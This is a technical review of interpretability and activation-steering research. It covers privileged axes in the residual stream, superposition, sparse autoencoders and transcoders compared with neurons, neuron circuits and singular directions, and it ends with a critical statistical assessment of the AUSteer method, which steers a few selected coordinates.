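The comparison between models used 627 sentences and matched Pythia-160M with each of the other 11 models and with a second copy of itself trained from a different random seed. The average score was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with randomly rotated ones. The difference was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) and was positive for all 12 pairs. The two copies of Pythia matched best, at 0.30, but rotation reduced their score by a similar amount, so whatever makes the axes recur is not specific to one architecture.

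For the second target, the human brain, the researchers matched stream coordinates with voxels, small cubes of brain tissue, in the language-responsive regions of nine volunteers who had read the same sentences in a scanner. They also tested five kinds of linguistic information. Three used pairs of one correct and one incorrect item: inflections of invented words, sentences with and without a grammatical error, and statements about categories, such as whether caterpillars are insects or gems. The other two used human ratings of 13,372 words, for how strongly people perceive the thing a word names through each sense and for the word's emotional content.

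| Target | Original axes minus random axes | Positive for |
|---|---|---|
| Other models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Brain, first experiment | 0.011 (0.065 against 0.054) | 12 of 12 models |
| Brain, second experiment | 0.019 (0.071 against 0.052) | 12 of 12 |
| Inflection of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
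| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The advantage also appeared for every target at all four depths tested, though it wasn't always statistically significant. It was close to zero in untrained models. Across five sizes of Pythia, the average gap between the original and random axes grew from 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end, and most of the increase came late. This fits the view that training creates the special axes and the architecture contributes little.

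Another result is more directly relevant to steering a few coordinates. The researchers trained linear models to predict the linguistic properties from the whole stream. In every model, the weight was concentrated on fewer coordinates with the original axes than with random axes.

To set an upper limit, they used gradient descent to search for the rotation that gave the best matches. This rotation beat the original axes for every model and target, scoring 0.78 on grammar and 0.68 on the inflection of invented words. They therefore call the original axes "partially canonical", meaning better than random but far from the best available.

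### How much the small advantage supports

The effect is consistent but small. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for 7.3% of the variance in the matched coordinate, and one of 0.25 for 6.3%. In the brain data, with all language voxels included, the original axes were only about a third of the way from random axes to the best rotation. The 12 models are not independent tests, because several belong to the same family and every comparison between models involves Pythia-160M.

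We can learn only a limited amount from the distance between the original axes and the best rotation, because De Varda and colleagues fitted that rotation to the targets. The linguistic tests contain only 23 target variables in total, and even the smallest streams have 768 coordinates, which leaves enough room for each variable to have its own axis. Their finding that a single rotation can serve all the tests at once is therefore unsurprising. The distance does show that anyone with labelled examples can find much better directions than the original axes.

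Large differences in variance between coordinates could have given the original coordinates an advantage over randomly rotated ones for reasons unrelated to meaning. If one coordinate varied far more than the others, it would dominate most of the new axes after a random rotation, and those axes would then be poor matches for targets related to any other coordinate. De Varda and colleagues reduced this risk by standardising the coordinates to equal variance. They also excluded the first token and final punctuation, whose huge activations had inflated the results.

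The advantage in the second brain experiment became marginal when the matching rule required a positive correlation instead of accepting either sign. The researchers traced this to the late layers of the largest GPT-2, where all coordinates share a strong common component.

With these reservations, the study is good evidence against the claim that stream coordinates are completely arbitrary. Examining single coordinates should teach a researcher a little more than examining random directions. The study isn't evidence that a typical coordinate represents one concept, and the researchers say that a privileged axis can respond to several unrelated things. A direction can also be special without being a coordinate. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) studies the row of W_U for the token the model is about to predict, and reports that the stream's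 structure is organised around this direction in 18 models.

The study measured correlations and did not change any activations, so we don't know whether editing an original coordinate steers the model more cleanly than editing a rotated one. It also reports averages, so a few coordinates could have a large advantage even though the average advantage is small. A steering method that selects its coordinates might find those few.

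There is no comparable evidence here for head outputs, because the kurtosis and matching tests described above all used the stream. Adam also trains W_V and W_O, so it could favour their axes in the same way. One mechanism that de Varda and colleagues propose for the stream is that a coordinate which gets most of its input from a few MLP neurons may inherit what those neurons respond to. This doesn't apply to head outputs, whose coordinates get their input from the stream through W_V, with no neurons in between.

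### Steering in a rotated basis as a control

The comparison used by de Varda and colleagues suggests a control for any method that steers single coordinates: run the same method in a randomly rotated basis. Let x be the activation that the method normally changes. Draw a random rotation matrix R with rows r_1, r_2 and so on, and compute Rx for all the contrastive pairs. Then let the method select its coordinates and their factors from these numbers as it would from the originals. If it selects a set S and adds γ_i times each coordinate, the steered activation is

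x + Σ_{i in S} γ_i (r_i · x) r_i.

With the original axes, r_i is e_i, and the formula reduces to ordinary coordinate steering. For LLaMA2-7B, R is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix for an MLP output and a 128 × 128 matrix for a head output. The control needs no training, and it also works in Gemma 2 because it rotates the activation only for the edit and then rotates it back, so the model doesn't have to be symmetric.

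Selecting random coordinates from the original basis tests whether the selection rule works better than chance. It can't test the choice of basis, because both versions of the method use the same axes. The control with random steering vectors, mentioned in the first section, tests whether the direction of a whole vector matters. Only the version with rotated coordinates tests whether the original coordinates are better than other possible ones.

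The comparison is fair only if the strength setting is tuned separately for each basis. Rotation spreads an outlier in one original coordinate over all the rotated ones, so the same factor changes the activation by a different amount. It would also help to compare the two versions when they do equal damage to unrelated tasks. A single rotation could do unusually well or badly by chance, so the result should be an average over several, such as the ten that de Varda and colleagues used.

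If steering works clearly better with the original axes than with rotated ones, that is causal evidence that the original axes matter for steering, which the correlations can't provide. If the rotated axes work equally well, changing a few coordinates may still be a useful way to steer, but it would work because of how the coordinates were selected or how few were changed, not because single coordinates carry meaning.

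## MLP neurons compared with learned features

The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so the axes of the MLP's hidden layer form a privileged basis. It is therefore reasonable to ask what a single neuron represents, though it may represent several things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls neurons "polysemantic" if they respond to several unrelated properties of the input. It reports that neurons with one clear meaning are common in some image models but seem rare in large language models. It attributes polysemanticity to superposition, which means storing more features in a vector than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents, such as a reference to a particular famous person.

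### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a model has to store three features in a vector of two numbers. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (−0.5, 0.87), w_3 = (−0.5, −0.87).

If only feature 1 is present, the vector is h = (1, 0). A later layer can read the features back by taking the dot product of h with each direction, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative numbers are interference, and a ReLU sets them to zero, leaving the correct answer (1, 0, 0).

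If features 1 and 2 are both present, h is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU turns these into (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the output has the right features at half their strength. If all three are present, h is (0, 0) and the information is lost. These errors matter little when features are rare, because if each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs with any feature have more than one.

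Neither coordinate of h represents a single feature. The first is 1 when feature 1 is present and −0.5 when either of the others is. The second is positive for feature 2 and negative for feature 3. Rotating the axes doesn't help, because two axes can't line up with three directions.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to test whether superposition occurs. Each network compressed a list of features x into a shorter vector Wx and reconstructed it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is a learned bias. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features if all five were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

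Vectors with more dimensions have room for far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. But the experiment used artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If a layer stores its features in superposition, its neurons are the wrong units, and researchers have to find the features' directions some other way. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for them by learning to reconstruct an activation x from a short list of active features:

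f = g(W_enc x + b), x ≈ W_dec f + c.

Here b and c are learned biases, and g is a nonlinearity that sets most entries of f to zero. The vector f usually has several times as many entries as x, so there can be more features than dimensions of x.

A transcoder is similar, but it takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output:

MLP(x) ≈ c + Σ_j a_j d_j, with a_j = g(e_j · x + b_j).

The encoder e_j determines when feature j is active, and the decoder d_j is what the feature adds to the output. A transcoder's formula is close to the key-value formula for an MLP without a gate, with a trained row and column for each feature, but a transcoder has more units and very few are active at once. One for Gemma 3 4B has 262,144 features for a layer with 10,240 neurons, and about 47 features are active on an average token. A transcoder approximates the MLP's computation rather than describing the contents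 of a vector, as an SAE does, so researchers can use it to follow a calculation from one layer to the next.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) attributes the preference for learned features largely to the fact that they score higher than neurons on automated tests of interpretability. Their disadvantage is that the methods used to learn them approximate the model, so whatever the features miss remains unexplained.

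### Tracing circuits through neurons

A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for a particular behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits made of neurons have to be larger than circuits made of SAE features. They used subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is", and they measured this preference as the difference between the two logits.

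To find the circuit, they estimated each neuron's contribution to that difference with a method called RelP. It freezes the normalisation denominators, the attention weights and the logistic factor inside each SiLU at their values for the current prompt. It then multiplies the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the neuron's activation by the change in that activation between "The parent" and "The parents". In a gated MLP, this still leaves a product of two input-dependent terms, so RelP halves the gradient there to avoid counting the same contribution twice. The circuit consists of the neurons with the highest scores.

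Arora and colleagues then returned to the original model and set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation. Faithfulness measures how much of the preference survives:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none),

where m is the average logit difference and "none" means that all the neurons have their average values. If the difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with no neurons and 3.6 with the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. Completeness uses the same formula after averaging out the circuit itself and keeping everything else. Despite its name, it should be close to 0, because a high value means that other neurons can produce the behaviour too.

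With RelP, about 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, were enough for near-perfect scores on both measures, averaged over four kinds of sentence. About the same number of features was needed with SAEs trained on MLP outputs. With Integrated Gradients, an older method that averages gradients over several intermediate activations, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues also found that neurons came close to SAE features in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

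The comparison with MLP outputs is even more relevant to coordinate steering, because AUSteer's MLP variant steers coordinates of the MLP output. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of these coordinates, so on this evidence neurons are more suitable to steer. But the experiment measured how many coordinates it takes to account for a behaviour, and the vector that needs fewer may not be the better one for steering.

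The comparison with SAEs has limits too. None of the SAEs used the hidden layer, so their features described different vectors from the neurons. Subject-verb agreement is also a simple task, and the test had only 40 held-out pairs for each kind of sentence. The attention heads kept running during the test, so the figure of 200 counts only the MLP neurons required, not the whole mechanism. The connections between neurons were much less sparse. With a starting set of 1,000 neurons, about 100,000 connections were needed to exceed 80% faithfulness.

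### Steering neurons on a two-step question

Arora and colleagues also studied how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 neurons for this question. They picked 23 neurons that had particularly meaningful automatically written descriptions of what activates them, and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4.

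Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state's name.

This is good causal evidence that some neurons have recognisable roles. It is weaker evidence about a typical neuron, because Arora and colleagues chose the 23 partly for their clear descriptions and left out the other 234. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them.

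Shabalin and Piotrowski steered a larger group of neurons by editing the model's weights. They provoked Gemma 3 27B with impossible puzzles and repeated rejections, and another model rated how distressed its responses sounded. They selected 41 neurons that seemed related to distress and multiplied their columns of W_down by −4, which is equivalent to multiplying the neurons' activations by −4. The share of conversations with a distress rating of at least 5 out of 10 fell from 66% to 31%, and scores on two general benchmarks stayed the same to three decimal places.

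### How many transcoder features are copies of neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many features in published transcoders closely match single neurons. To compare them, they first had to give each neuron one input direction, because a gated neuron has two input rows, w_gate and w_up. Let g and u be the dot products of these rows with the input x. When g is large and positive, the activation function leaves it almost unchanged, so the neuron's value is about gu and its gradient with respect to x is about

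u w_gate + g w_up.

If u is close to g, the gradient points along w_up + w_gate. If u is close to −g, it points along w_up − w_gate. They therefore treated each neuron as two units, one for positive values and one for negative values, with these two directions as their respective encoders. The decoder is the neuron's column of W_down, negated for the negative unit.

A "neuron feature" is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder both have a high cosine similarity with those of the same neuron. The cut-off is 0.6 in some tests and 0.7 in others. The table uses 0.7 and gives averages over each half of the model's layers for five of the 13 transcoders examined.

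| Transcoder for | Share of all features, later half | Share of active features, earlier half | Share of active features, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (smaller number of active features) | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 7.9% | 42% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |

Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries but are active much more often than other features. The paper's claim that they make up over half of the active features holds in the later layers of seven of the 13 transcoders. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active only about a third as often as its neuron, so it covers only some of the contexts in which the neuron is active.

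Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the transcoder's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how its output responds to small changes in the input, with that of the real MLP. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, the same for the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for the remaining features alone. The remaining features contribute little to matching the MLP's local behaviour, though they may still help predict its output.

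### Features that recur across training runs

A feature that reflects something in the model should reappear when researchers retrain the dictionary from a different random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B and looked for features that matched across each pair, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder. With TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest features at each token, a dictionary of 32,000 features had about 9,800 that recurred, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. Widening the dictionary to a million features raised the number that recurred to only 22,000, about half of which were neuron features.

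Results were very different for JumpReLU transcoders, which give each feature its own learned threshold and drop any activation below it. With a dictionary of 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred, but there were only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 of the recurring features were not neuron features. This undermines the paper's broad claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP, especially as most of the published transcoders it examines use JumpReLU. Shabalin and Piotrowski report the result but do not explain these features.

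The type of transcoder also affects how far features move during training. In the TopK version, features that didn't match neurons often stayed close to their random starting directions, which suggests training had not fully determined them. Most active features in the JumpReLU version moved a long way.

### Which units are easier to interpret

To compare the interpretability of neurons and transcoder features, Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten texts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then asked it which unit an additional text activated. When all the texts came from the strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. When the texts came from the full range of activations, neurons scored noticeably worse. A neuron that seems to have one meaning at its highest activations can therefore be polysemantic at lower ones.

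The researchers also tried to predict properties such as sentiment or toxicity from a single neuron or feature in 113 classification tasks. Neurons had a higher average score than features in all eight models tested, by 0.011 to 0.071 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a unit can predict a property without representing it, as a test on 1,500 common word pairs such as "social security" shows. In the early layers of Gemma 3 4B, eight neurons together detected a pair almost perfectly. Yet the text that most activated the best single neuron for each pair never contained the pair. The text that most activated the best transcoder feature contained it in 75.6% of cases.

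This advantage depends on the transcoder. In Qwen 3 4B, the rate was 21.7% for a transcoder with a special training objective and 2.6% for an ordinary one, compared with 0.6% for neurons.

### What the remaining features add

Some transcoder features do seem to separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" but also to "transparent", another to various colours and the word "color", and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". One TopK transcoder had features whose strongest activations were all on the word "red". The decoder of one of these features was approximately

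0.68 n_1 + 0.38 n_2 + 0.15 n_3 + 0.09 n_4,

where n_1 and n_2 are the output directions of the "red or transparent" neuron and the colour neuron, and n_3 and n_4 belong to two weaker neurons. The combination had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the decoder, against 0.73 for n_1 alone. This is what we would expect if the layer stored "red" in superposition, though Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the evidence preliminary and are not sure that the model itself uses such features.

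An experiment on arithmetic is harder to interpret. Earlier research had found 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that are important for addition, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the MLP output. Removing all 87 reduced the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that matched neurons well reduced it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 as artefacts of training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy far more than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 may matter in combination with the others.

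Features and neurons also differ in how well they can replace the MLP. Keeping only the few dozen strongest neurons at each token approximates the full MLP output poorly. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a single linear correction for this approximation, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, although transcoders still reconstructed the MLP output more accurately. They conclude that part of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't matter for the model's behaviour. However, they trained the correction partly to match the original predictions, so a fair comparison would tune the transcoders in the same way.

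### Singular directions of heads and MLPs

We can also get units from the weights without using the original coordinates or training a dictionary. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as

M = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ,

where the input directions v_k are perpendicular to each other, as are the output directions u_k, and σ_k is the strength of unit k. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has a unit of strength 3 along (1, 1)/√2 and one of strength 1 along (1, −1)/√2. For the input (1, 0), these units add (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which sum to the correct output, (2, 1). Neither unit lies along a coordinate axis.

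*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) decomposes the weights of GPT-2 Small. For each attention head, it decomposes the product of W_O and W_V, which determines what the head writes, and the product of the query and key matrices, which determines where the head attends. Neither product depends on the arbitrary axes inside the head. An MLP has a nonlinearity between its two matrices, so each one has to be decomposed separately. The resulting units of the output matrix mix neurons, so they don't follow the hidden layer's privileged axes.

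To find the units that matter for a task, they gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1. At 1, the unit receives its normal input, and at 0 it receives the input from a slightly altered prompt with a different answer. They trained these weights to keep the model's predictions close to the original while bringing as many as possible to 0.

Dropping 91% of the units lowered accuracy from 79% to 70% on a task where the model has to work out which of two people received something. On choosing "he" or "she", dropping 97% lowered accuracy from 77% to 75%. On the third task, predicting a number greater than the one in the prompt, dropping 95% gave an exact-match score of only 0.33, so a small set of units doesn't always reproduce the model's answers.

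One head that earlier studies had linked to the first task contained units that seemed to have different roles. One unit was positive for names and negative for words like "went" and "gave", and another was very large at the first token of a prompt. Ahmad and colleagues could also switch the model between "he" and "she" by changing a single number along one direction. These examples are useful, but they all come from one small model. The method also assumes that the singular directions are meaningful, while the mathematics only guarantees that they are perpendicular.

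### Choosing between the units

The table compares the units as tools for studying a finished model.

| Unit | Training cost | Reconstruction | Stability across seeds | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | none | exact with all neurons | nothing to retrain | strong activations often clear, weaker ones more mixed |
| SAE and transcoder features | one dictionary per layer, or one for several layers | approximate | varies with the type of dictionary | better for weaker activations and some narrow concepts |
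| Singular directions | none, but a set of weights for each task | exact with all directions | nothing to retrain, though the task weights may vary | a few examples in GPT-2 Small |

Learning features takes a moderate amount of compute for one layer but much more for a whole model. Shabalin and Piotrowski used about 490 million tokens to train each TopK transcoder. SAEs can also be unstable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two on the MLP output of the same layer, only 4.8% of the features appeared in both.

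Neurons are a good starting point because they need no extra training, they leave no unexplained error, and a small number can account for at least some behaviours. But a neuron's strongest activations can mislead researchers about its meaning, and a narrow concept may not have its own neuron. A dictionary is worth training when the question concerns such a concept or a neuron's weaker activations, provided the researcher checks that the relevant features recur in a second training run and affect the model's output.

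Neurons may be a better choice in mixture-of-experts models, which have many more of them. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, about half the number of features in a typical transcoder. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, another mixture-of-experts model, the best neuron among the selectively used experts matched its word pair in 20.1% of cases, compared with none in Gemma 3 4B. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend not using transcoders for these models at all, but they have much less evidence for this advice because their main measurements come from models with a single MLP per layer.

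## AUSteer: selecting and scaling a few coordinates

AUSteer steers a few of the original coordinates of head outputs or MLP outputs, without a trained dictionary. It ranks the coordinates by how consistently they differ between good and bad answers, then multiplies the highest-ranked ones by a large factor. Feng and colleagues report that steering at most 100 coordinates beats methods that steer hundreds or thousands. Most of the gains over the unsteered model look real, but the experiments don't show that they come from steering fewer coordinates.

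### Scoring the coordinates

AUSteer starts from up to 1,000 contrastive pairs per task. For commonsense questions, each pair contains the question with the correct answer and the same question with a randomly chosen wrong answer. For maths problems, a sentence encoder picks the wrong answer closest in meaning to the right one. For free text, the pairs contrast safe responses with toxic ones, or responses people preferred with ones they liked less.

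The model reads both texts, and for each coordinate i and pair j we subtract one value from the other:

m_ij = x_ij⁺ − x_ij⁻.

Feng and colleagues call this difference the "activation momentum". They then count how often it is positive or negative:

r_i^pos = share of pairs with m_ij > 0, r_i^neg = share of pairs with m_ij < 0.

A coordinate's score is the larger of these two shares. If its differences in five pairs are 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, then r^pos is 0.8, r^neg is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. AUSteer ranks the coordinates of all layers together by score and keeps the top k.

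Counting signs ignores the size of the differences. If a coordinate is 0.01 higher in the good text in nine pairs and 5 lower in the tenth, its r^pos is 0.9, although its average difference is −0.49. AUSteer counts signs because activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so a ranking by average difference would favour the later layers. Dividing each average difference by its standard deviation would also make layers comparable, while keeping some information about size.

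High scores are unlikely to be due to chance. With 1,000 pairs, r^pos for a coordinate unrelated to the answers has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. LLaMA2-7B has 131,072 MLP-output coordinates, and if all of them were irrelevant and independent, the best score would be about 0.57. So a coordinate that scores 0.8 responds to the difference between the texts. On Gemma 2 9B, 300 to 500 pairs gave about the same accuracy as 1,000.

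But both texts already contain an answer, so a high score means that the coordinate reacts differently after the model has read a right answer. The coordinate may not help the model produce one.

A single coordinate may also be a worse detector than a combination. Suppose that 100 independent coordinates are each higher in the good text by half a standard deviation on average, so that each is higher in 69% of pairs. Their sum is then higher in practically all pairs, but AUSteer scores every coordinate separately and would give each only 0.69. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes a measure for whole directions, the discriminability index d′, which is how far apart the good and bad examples lie along the difference of means.

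### Multiplying by 41 or by −39

The factor for a selected coordinate depends on which share is larger:

γ_i = α r_i^pos if r_i^pos > r_i^neg, and γ_i = −α r_i^neg otherwise.

AUSteer then multiplies x_i by 1 + γ_i. The strength α is the same for all coordinates, so those with higher scores get larger factors. With α = 50 and a share of 0.8, γ_i is 40 or −40, so the coordinate is multiplied by 41, or by −39, which also reverses its sign.

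The update has a more serious problem with negative activations. The table shows how the update changes a coordinate whose value on a new prompt is 0.1 or −0.1.

| In good examples, the coordinate is usually | Old value | New value | Direction of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| higher | 0.1 | 4.1 | towards the good examples |
| higher | −0.1 | −4.1 | away from them |
| lower | 0.1 | −3.9 | towards the good examples |
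| lower | −0.1 | 3.9 | away from them |

Adding γ_i x_i moves a coordinate in the intended direction only when x_i is positive. The rule would never push a ReLU neuron the wrong way, because its value is never negative, but the outputs of heads and MLPs can have either sign. Adding γ_i|x_i| instead would always push in the intended direction. The result would also not depend on the arbitrary signs inside a head, though the change would no longer match a fixed edit of the weights.

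A change in the right direction can still be far too large. If the coordinate averages 0.12 in the good examples and 0.08 in the bad ones, a value of 4.1 is far outside the model's normal range.

### Steering one coordinate at a time

An experiment with LLaMA2-7B-Chat on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, motivated the method. Feng and colleagues steered every fourth coordinate of the 7th attention head in layer 27, one at a time, for a total of 32 of the head's 128 coordinates. They compared the results with ITI and SADI, which steer the whole head. ITI adds a fixed vector to the head's output, and SADI multiplies the output by a fixed factor.

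| Intervention | Accuracy on BoolQ |
|---|---|
| None | 70.52% |
| ITI | 71.56% |
| SADI | 73.70% |
| Coordinate 84 alone | 74.53% |

Other coordinates made the model worse. Steering coordinates 28, 40, 84 and 92 together gave an even better result than steering 84 alone, but adding two harmful coordinates to the group made the result worse again. The pattern was similar for two other heads and for the MLP outputs of two layers, where one coordinate in every 100 was tested.

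The test has 3,270 questions, so an accuracy of about 70% has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. Coordinate 84 beats the unsteered model by 4 points, or 131 questions, which is too much to be luck even for the best of 32 attempts. It beats SADI by only 27 questions, or about one standard error. If 32 interventions were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would beat the average by about two standard errors. All 32 were tested on the same questions, which makes their errors less independent and reduces the role of luck, but a lead of one standard error is still weak evidence. The group of four has the same problem, because the researchers apparently chose its members by their accuracy on the questions they also used to test it.

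It is also hard to tell better judgement from a change in bias on a yes-or-no test. If the unsteered model answers "no" too often, a coordinate that pushes every answer towards "yes" will raise accuracy. Feng and colleagues show that coordinate 84 promotes "yes" and suppresses "no", but their example is a question whose correct answer is "yes". To rule out a change in bias, they would need to show that the same coordinate promotes "no" when "no" is correct.

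### Comparison with ITI, CAA, SADI and STA

The main experiments compare AUSteer with four methods:

- ITI (inference-time intervention) uses trained probes to find the attention heads that best separate good from bad answers, and adds a fixed vector to their outputs.
- CAA (contrastive activation addition) is the method of Panickssery and colleagues, which adds a difference of means to the residual stream.
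- SADI comes from Wang, Yang and Peng (2024), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*. It selects the components with the largest average differences and multiplies them all by 1 + δ, where δ is positive.
- STA comes from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*. It selects SAE features that are stronger and more often active in good answers, turns them back into a single vector and adds that to the stream.

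The table gives average accuracy on BoolQ, COPA (choosing a cause or effect), WinoGrande (filling a gap in a sentence) and two sets of maths word problems, SVAMP and MAWPS.

| Method | Coordinates steered | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56.01 | 78.21 | 78.64 |
| ITI | hundreds to thousands | 58.97 | 81.17 | 80.16 |
| CAA | 3,584 or 4,096 | 58.47 | 81.11 | 80.63 |
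| SADI, whole heads | hundreds to thousands | 59.49 | 82.05 | 80.80 |
| STA | 3,584 | – | 81.86 | – |
| AUSteer, heads | up to 100 | 59.64 | 82.83 | 83.21 |
| AUSteer, MLP outputs | up to 100 | 61.34 | 83.96 | 81.50 |

One of the two AUSteer variants has the best score in all 15 combinations of model and task, which is a strong result even though having two variants gives AUSteer two chances at the best score. The size of the lead is less certain because the test sets are small: SVAMP has 300 questions, MAWPS 355 and COPA 500. For LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the standard error of the five-task average is roughly 0.9 points, so the head variant's 0.15-point lead over SADI is negligible and the MLP variant's 1.85-point lead is suggestive. COPA accounts for 43% of the MLP variant's lead, and for 54% of the corresponding lead on Gemma 2.

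The table also leaves out the versions of SADI that most resemble AUSteer. Wang, Yang and Peng had already steered single coordinates, both in the hidden states (SADI-HIDDEN) and in the MLP's hidden layer (SADI-NEURON). Feng and colleagues report only the version that steers whole heads, because it has the best average. If we take the best version of each method for each task, the results on LLaMA2-7B-Chat are almost the same:

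| Task | Best SADI version | Best AUSteer version | Difference in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 76.25 (hidden states) | 76.27 (heads) | about 1 |
| COPA | 82.20 (neurons) | 82.80 (MLP outputs) | 3 |
| WinoGrande | 53.04 (whole heads) | 53.28 (MLP outputs) | 3 |

SADI's results also contradict the idea that steering single coordinates is generally better. Across seven multiple-choice tasks, steering whole heads gave an average accuracy of 70.08%, neurons 67.24% and single coordinates of the hidden states 66.14%, compared with 64.85% without steering. The hidden-state version was erratic, lowering accuracy on StoryCloze, a test of choosing story endings, from 65.06% to 55.99%.

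AUSteer also does well on free text. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic responses, its MLP variant raised the detoxification score on LLaMA2-7B-Chat to 89.24, compared with 86.32 for SADI. On Gemma 2, STA was slightly ahead, with 99.33 to AUSteer's 99.25. Feng and colleagues also asked GPT-5-mini to compare steered and unsteered responses to 200 general prompts. The MLP variant's win rate exceeded the original model's by 22 to 34 points, compared with 13.5 to 27 for the best competing method on each model. Three human annotators saw smaller differences, rating AUSteer 0.1 to 0.2 points above SADI on a five-point scale and slightly below STA for quality on Gemma 2.

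AUSteer also improved larger models, though these tests included no other steering methods. In a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B, WinoGrande accuracy rose from 78.14% to 79.95%. COPA accuracy rose from 98.6% to 99.2%, a gain of three correct answers.

### What the gain depends on

On Gemma 2 9B, Feng and colleagues replaced one part of the MLP variant at a time:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
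| Full method | 83.96 |
| Select by average difference, as in SADI | 83.12 |
| Same strength for every selected coordinate | 83.04 |
| Add a fixed vector instead of multiplying | 82.05 |
| Select coordinates at random | 79.08 |
| No steering | 78.21 |

Selection matters, because random coordinates give only 0.87 of the 5.75 points the full method gains. The selection rule matters much less, since replacing the sign count with the average difference reduces the gain by 0.84 points, which is close to the standard error of the average.

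The fixed-vector version of AUSteer helps separate the effect of steering few coordinates from the effect of how AUSteer changes them. It still steers only a few coordinates but adds the same amount on every prompt, as ITI and CAA do. Its lead over CAA shrinks to 0.94 points, and the comparison isn't clean because CAA acts on the residual stream. When Wang, Yang and Peng steered whole heads on COPA, scaling the heads gave 78.8% and adding a fixed vector gave 71.2%. So part of AUSteer's gain may come from multiplying activations, which doesn't require steering only a few coordinates.

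The most direct evidence for steering few coordinates comes from COPA on LLaMA2-7B-Chat:

| Coordinates steered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70.8% |
| under 100 | 82.8% |
| 200 | 77.2% |
| 500 | 73.2% |
| 1,000 | 70.8% |
| 10,000 | 70.4% |

Changing many coordinates can help. On the same model and task, CAA changes 4,096 coordinates and reaches 75.2%, and SADI steers whole heads and reaches 78.8%. Feng and colleagues conclude that steering more units adds irrelevant or harmful signals, but the decline may be specific to AUSteer's update.

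There is a geometric reason to expect this. Multiplying a whole head output by one positive factor keeps its direction, but AUSteer multiplies some coordinates by a large positive factor and others by a large negative one. If all coordinates have the same size and we multiply half of them by 41 and half by −39, the new vector is at an angle of 89 degrees to the old one. Almost nothing of the original activation remains, however useful each coordinate might be by itself. A much smaller α would avoid the damage but would also have little effect. If tuning settled on such weak settings, that would explain the flat results from 1,000 coordinates upwards, but the paper doesn't list the strengths for this experiment.

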